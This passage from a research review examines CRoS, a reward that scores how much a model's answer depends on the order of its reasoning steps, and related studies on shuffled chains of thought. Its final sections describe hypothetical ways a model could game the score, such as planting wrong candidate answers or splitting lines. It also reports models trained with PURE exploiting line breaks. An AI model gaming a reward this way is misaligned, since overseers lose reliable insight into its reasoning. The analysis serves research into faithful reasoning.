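CRoS also lowered the refusal rate on two other tests, from 11.3% to 4.0% on a set of unsolvable problems and from 51.3% to 47.1% on SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its chain is more likely to produce an answer in the chain and repeat it in its response when it should decline. They think this may be an inherent drawback of making answers depend on reasoning. Another possible cause is that every training puzzle had an answer and the model was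 never rewarded for declining. The outcome reward also lowered all three refusal rates, and CRoS may have strengthened that effect.

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In Conflict* (March 2026) proposes a way to predict when training on a model's reasoning makes that reasoning less informative to a reader. It divides the reward into one part for the output and one for the chain of thought. The two parts conflict when the model needs certain reasoning to earn the output reward but loses some of the chain-of-thought reward by writing that reasoning down. Training then tends to make the chain less informative. The paper predicts little change if the two parts are independent, and a more informative chain if the same reasoning earns both.

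This fits the results for the rival measures. Checking and exploring help a model solve puzzles, but Early Answering and CIR penalize checks that come after the answer, and Adding Mistakes penalizes corrections. Acknowledgement of hints fell to 4.8%, 10.7% and 16.1% under these three rewards. CRoS conflicts less with solving the puzzles because it does not penalize a reasoning chain for being long or for correcting an inserted error. The paper's framework does not explain why acknowledgement rose so much under CRoS, since the training puzzles contained no hints.

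### Does order show whether the model uses its reasoning?

CRoS assumes that if an answer depends on the reasoning, it also depends on the order of the steps. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against this for large models. The researchers had three models write chains of thought, shuffled the lines, and made each model answer immediately from its own shuffled chain. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the original order and then with shuffled lines.

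| Model | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | CodeElo (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 / 78.0 | 58.1 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 / 90.9 | 71.2 / 71.2 | 50.3 / 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.7 / 89.7 | 78.8 / 78.8 | 63.5 / 61.0 |

In mathematics, shuffling the chains made almost no difference, but removing them reduced accuracy to 0% for two models and 4% for GPT-OSS-120B. A scramble score would therefore be near zero for many of these chains even though the answer depends on them. Order mattered more in programming, where shuffling lowered scores by 2 to 10 points, although the paper's abstract puts the loss below half a point.

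Part of the reason is that a chain usually contains the answer, and a model can find it anywhere in the text. But when Chen and colleagues hid every occurrence of the answer from GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on AIME was 73.3% with the lines in order and 71.3% with them shuffled. The model could apparently work out most answers from the remaining numbers, whatever their order.

In small models, the order of reasoning steps can affect accuracy for reasons that have little to do with logic. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied how models with 1 to 3 billion parameters solve grade-school arithmetic problems. Shuffling all the steps lowered accuracy, but keeping the step with the answer last and shuffling the rest recovered 99% of the loss for a Qwen model and 93% for a Llama model. These models mostly copy the last number that looks like an answer. When Liu added a wrong number in that position,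 they copied it 87% to 95% of the time.

A scramble score from such a model would therefore depend mainly on whether the shuffle moves the answer. In short chains it almost always does, because the filter removes mild shuffles. A four-step chain has 15 orders that pass the filter, and only one of them keeps the last line last.

It is unclear how far this applies to Yu and colleagues' experiment. Their model is larger, and Liu found much less copying at 7 and 8 billion parameters. Order also mattered more on logic puzzles with no number to copy, and these are closer to some of the tasks used for CRoS. A simple check would be to recompute the score with the last line kept in place. If most of the score disappeared, the original score would mainly be measuring the position of the answer.

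### How a model might game the scramble score

Yu and colleagues found little shortening of chains or reduction in exploration under CRoS. They did not test several other ways a model could raise its score, and the following ones are hypothetical.

A model could exploit this reward by writing wrong candidate answers on earlier lines and the right one on the last. Most shuffles would then put a wrong answer last. If the frozen model tends to copy the last number, the right answer would become much less likely after shuffling, and the reward would favour chains with misleading intermediate answers. This exploit should work best when the frozen model is small and the task is arithmetic.

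The model can also exploit line breaks, because it decides where to put them. If it spreads one equation over several lines, shuffling the lines breaks up the equation as well as the argument. If it put each word on its own line, a line shuffle would become a word shuffle, with no change to the reasoning. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the effect could be large. Shuffling whole lines lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME by 0.4 points, while shuffling all the words lowered it to 62.2%. Models trained with PURE exploited line breaks the opposite way, by leaving out the blank lines that separated steps.

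The reward could also discourage clear writing. "Adding 5 to the 12 apples from Monday gives 17" is easier to check than "Add 5 to that", which depends on the line before it. But the clearer step would tend to score lower because it is also easier to understand after shuffling. A verification step that repeats the final answer would have the same disadvantage, because the shuffled chain would then contain the answer twice.

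The ranking limits the extra reward from any of these tricks to 0.3. Training can still favour them, because even a small change in score can move a correct response to the top of its group and add the full 0.3. Tracking the average line length and the number of wrong candidate answers during training would reveal the first two tricks. Dividing the chain at sentence ends instead of line breaks would make the second trick harder.
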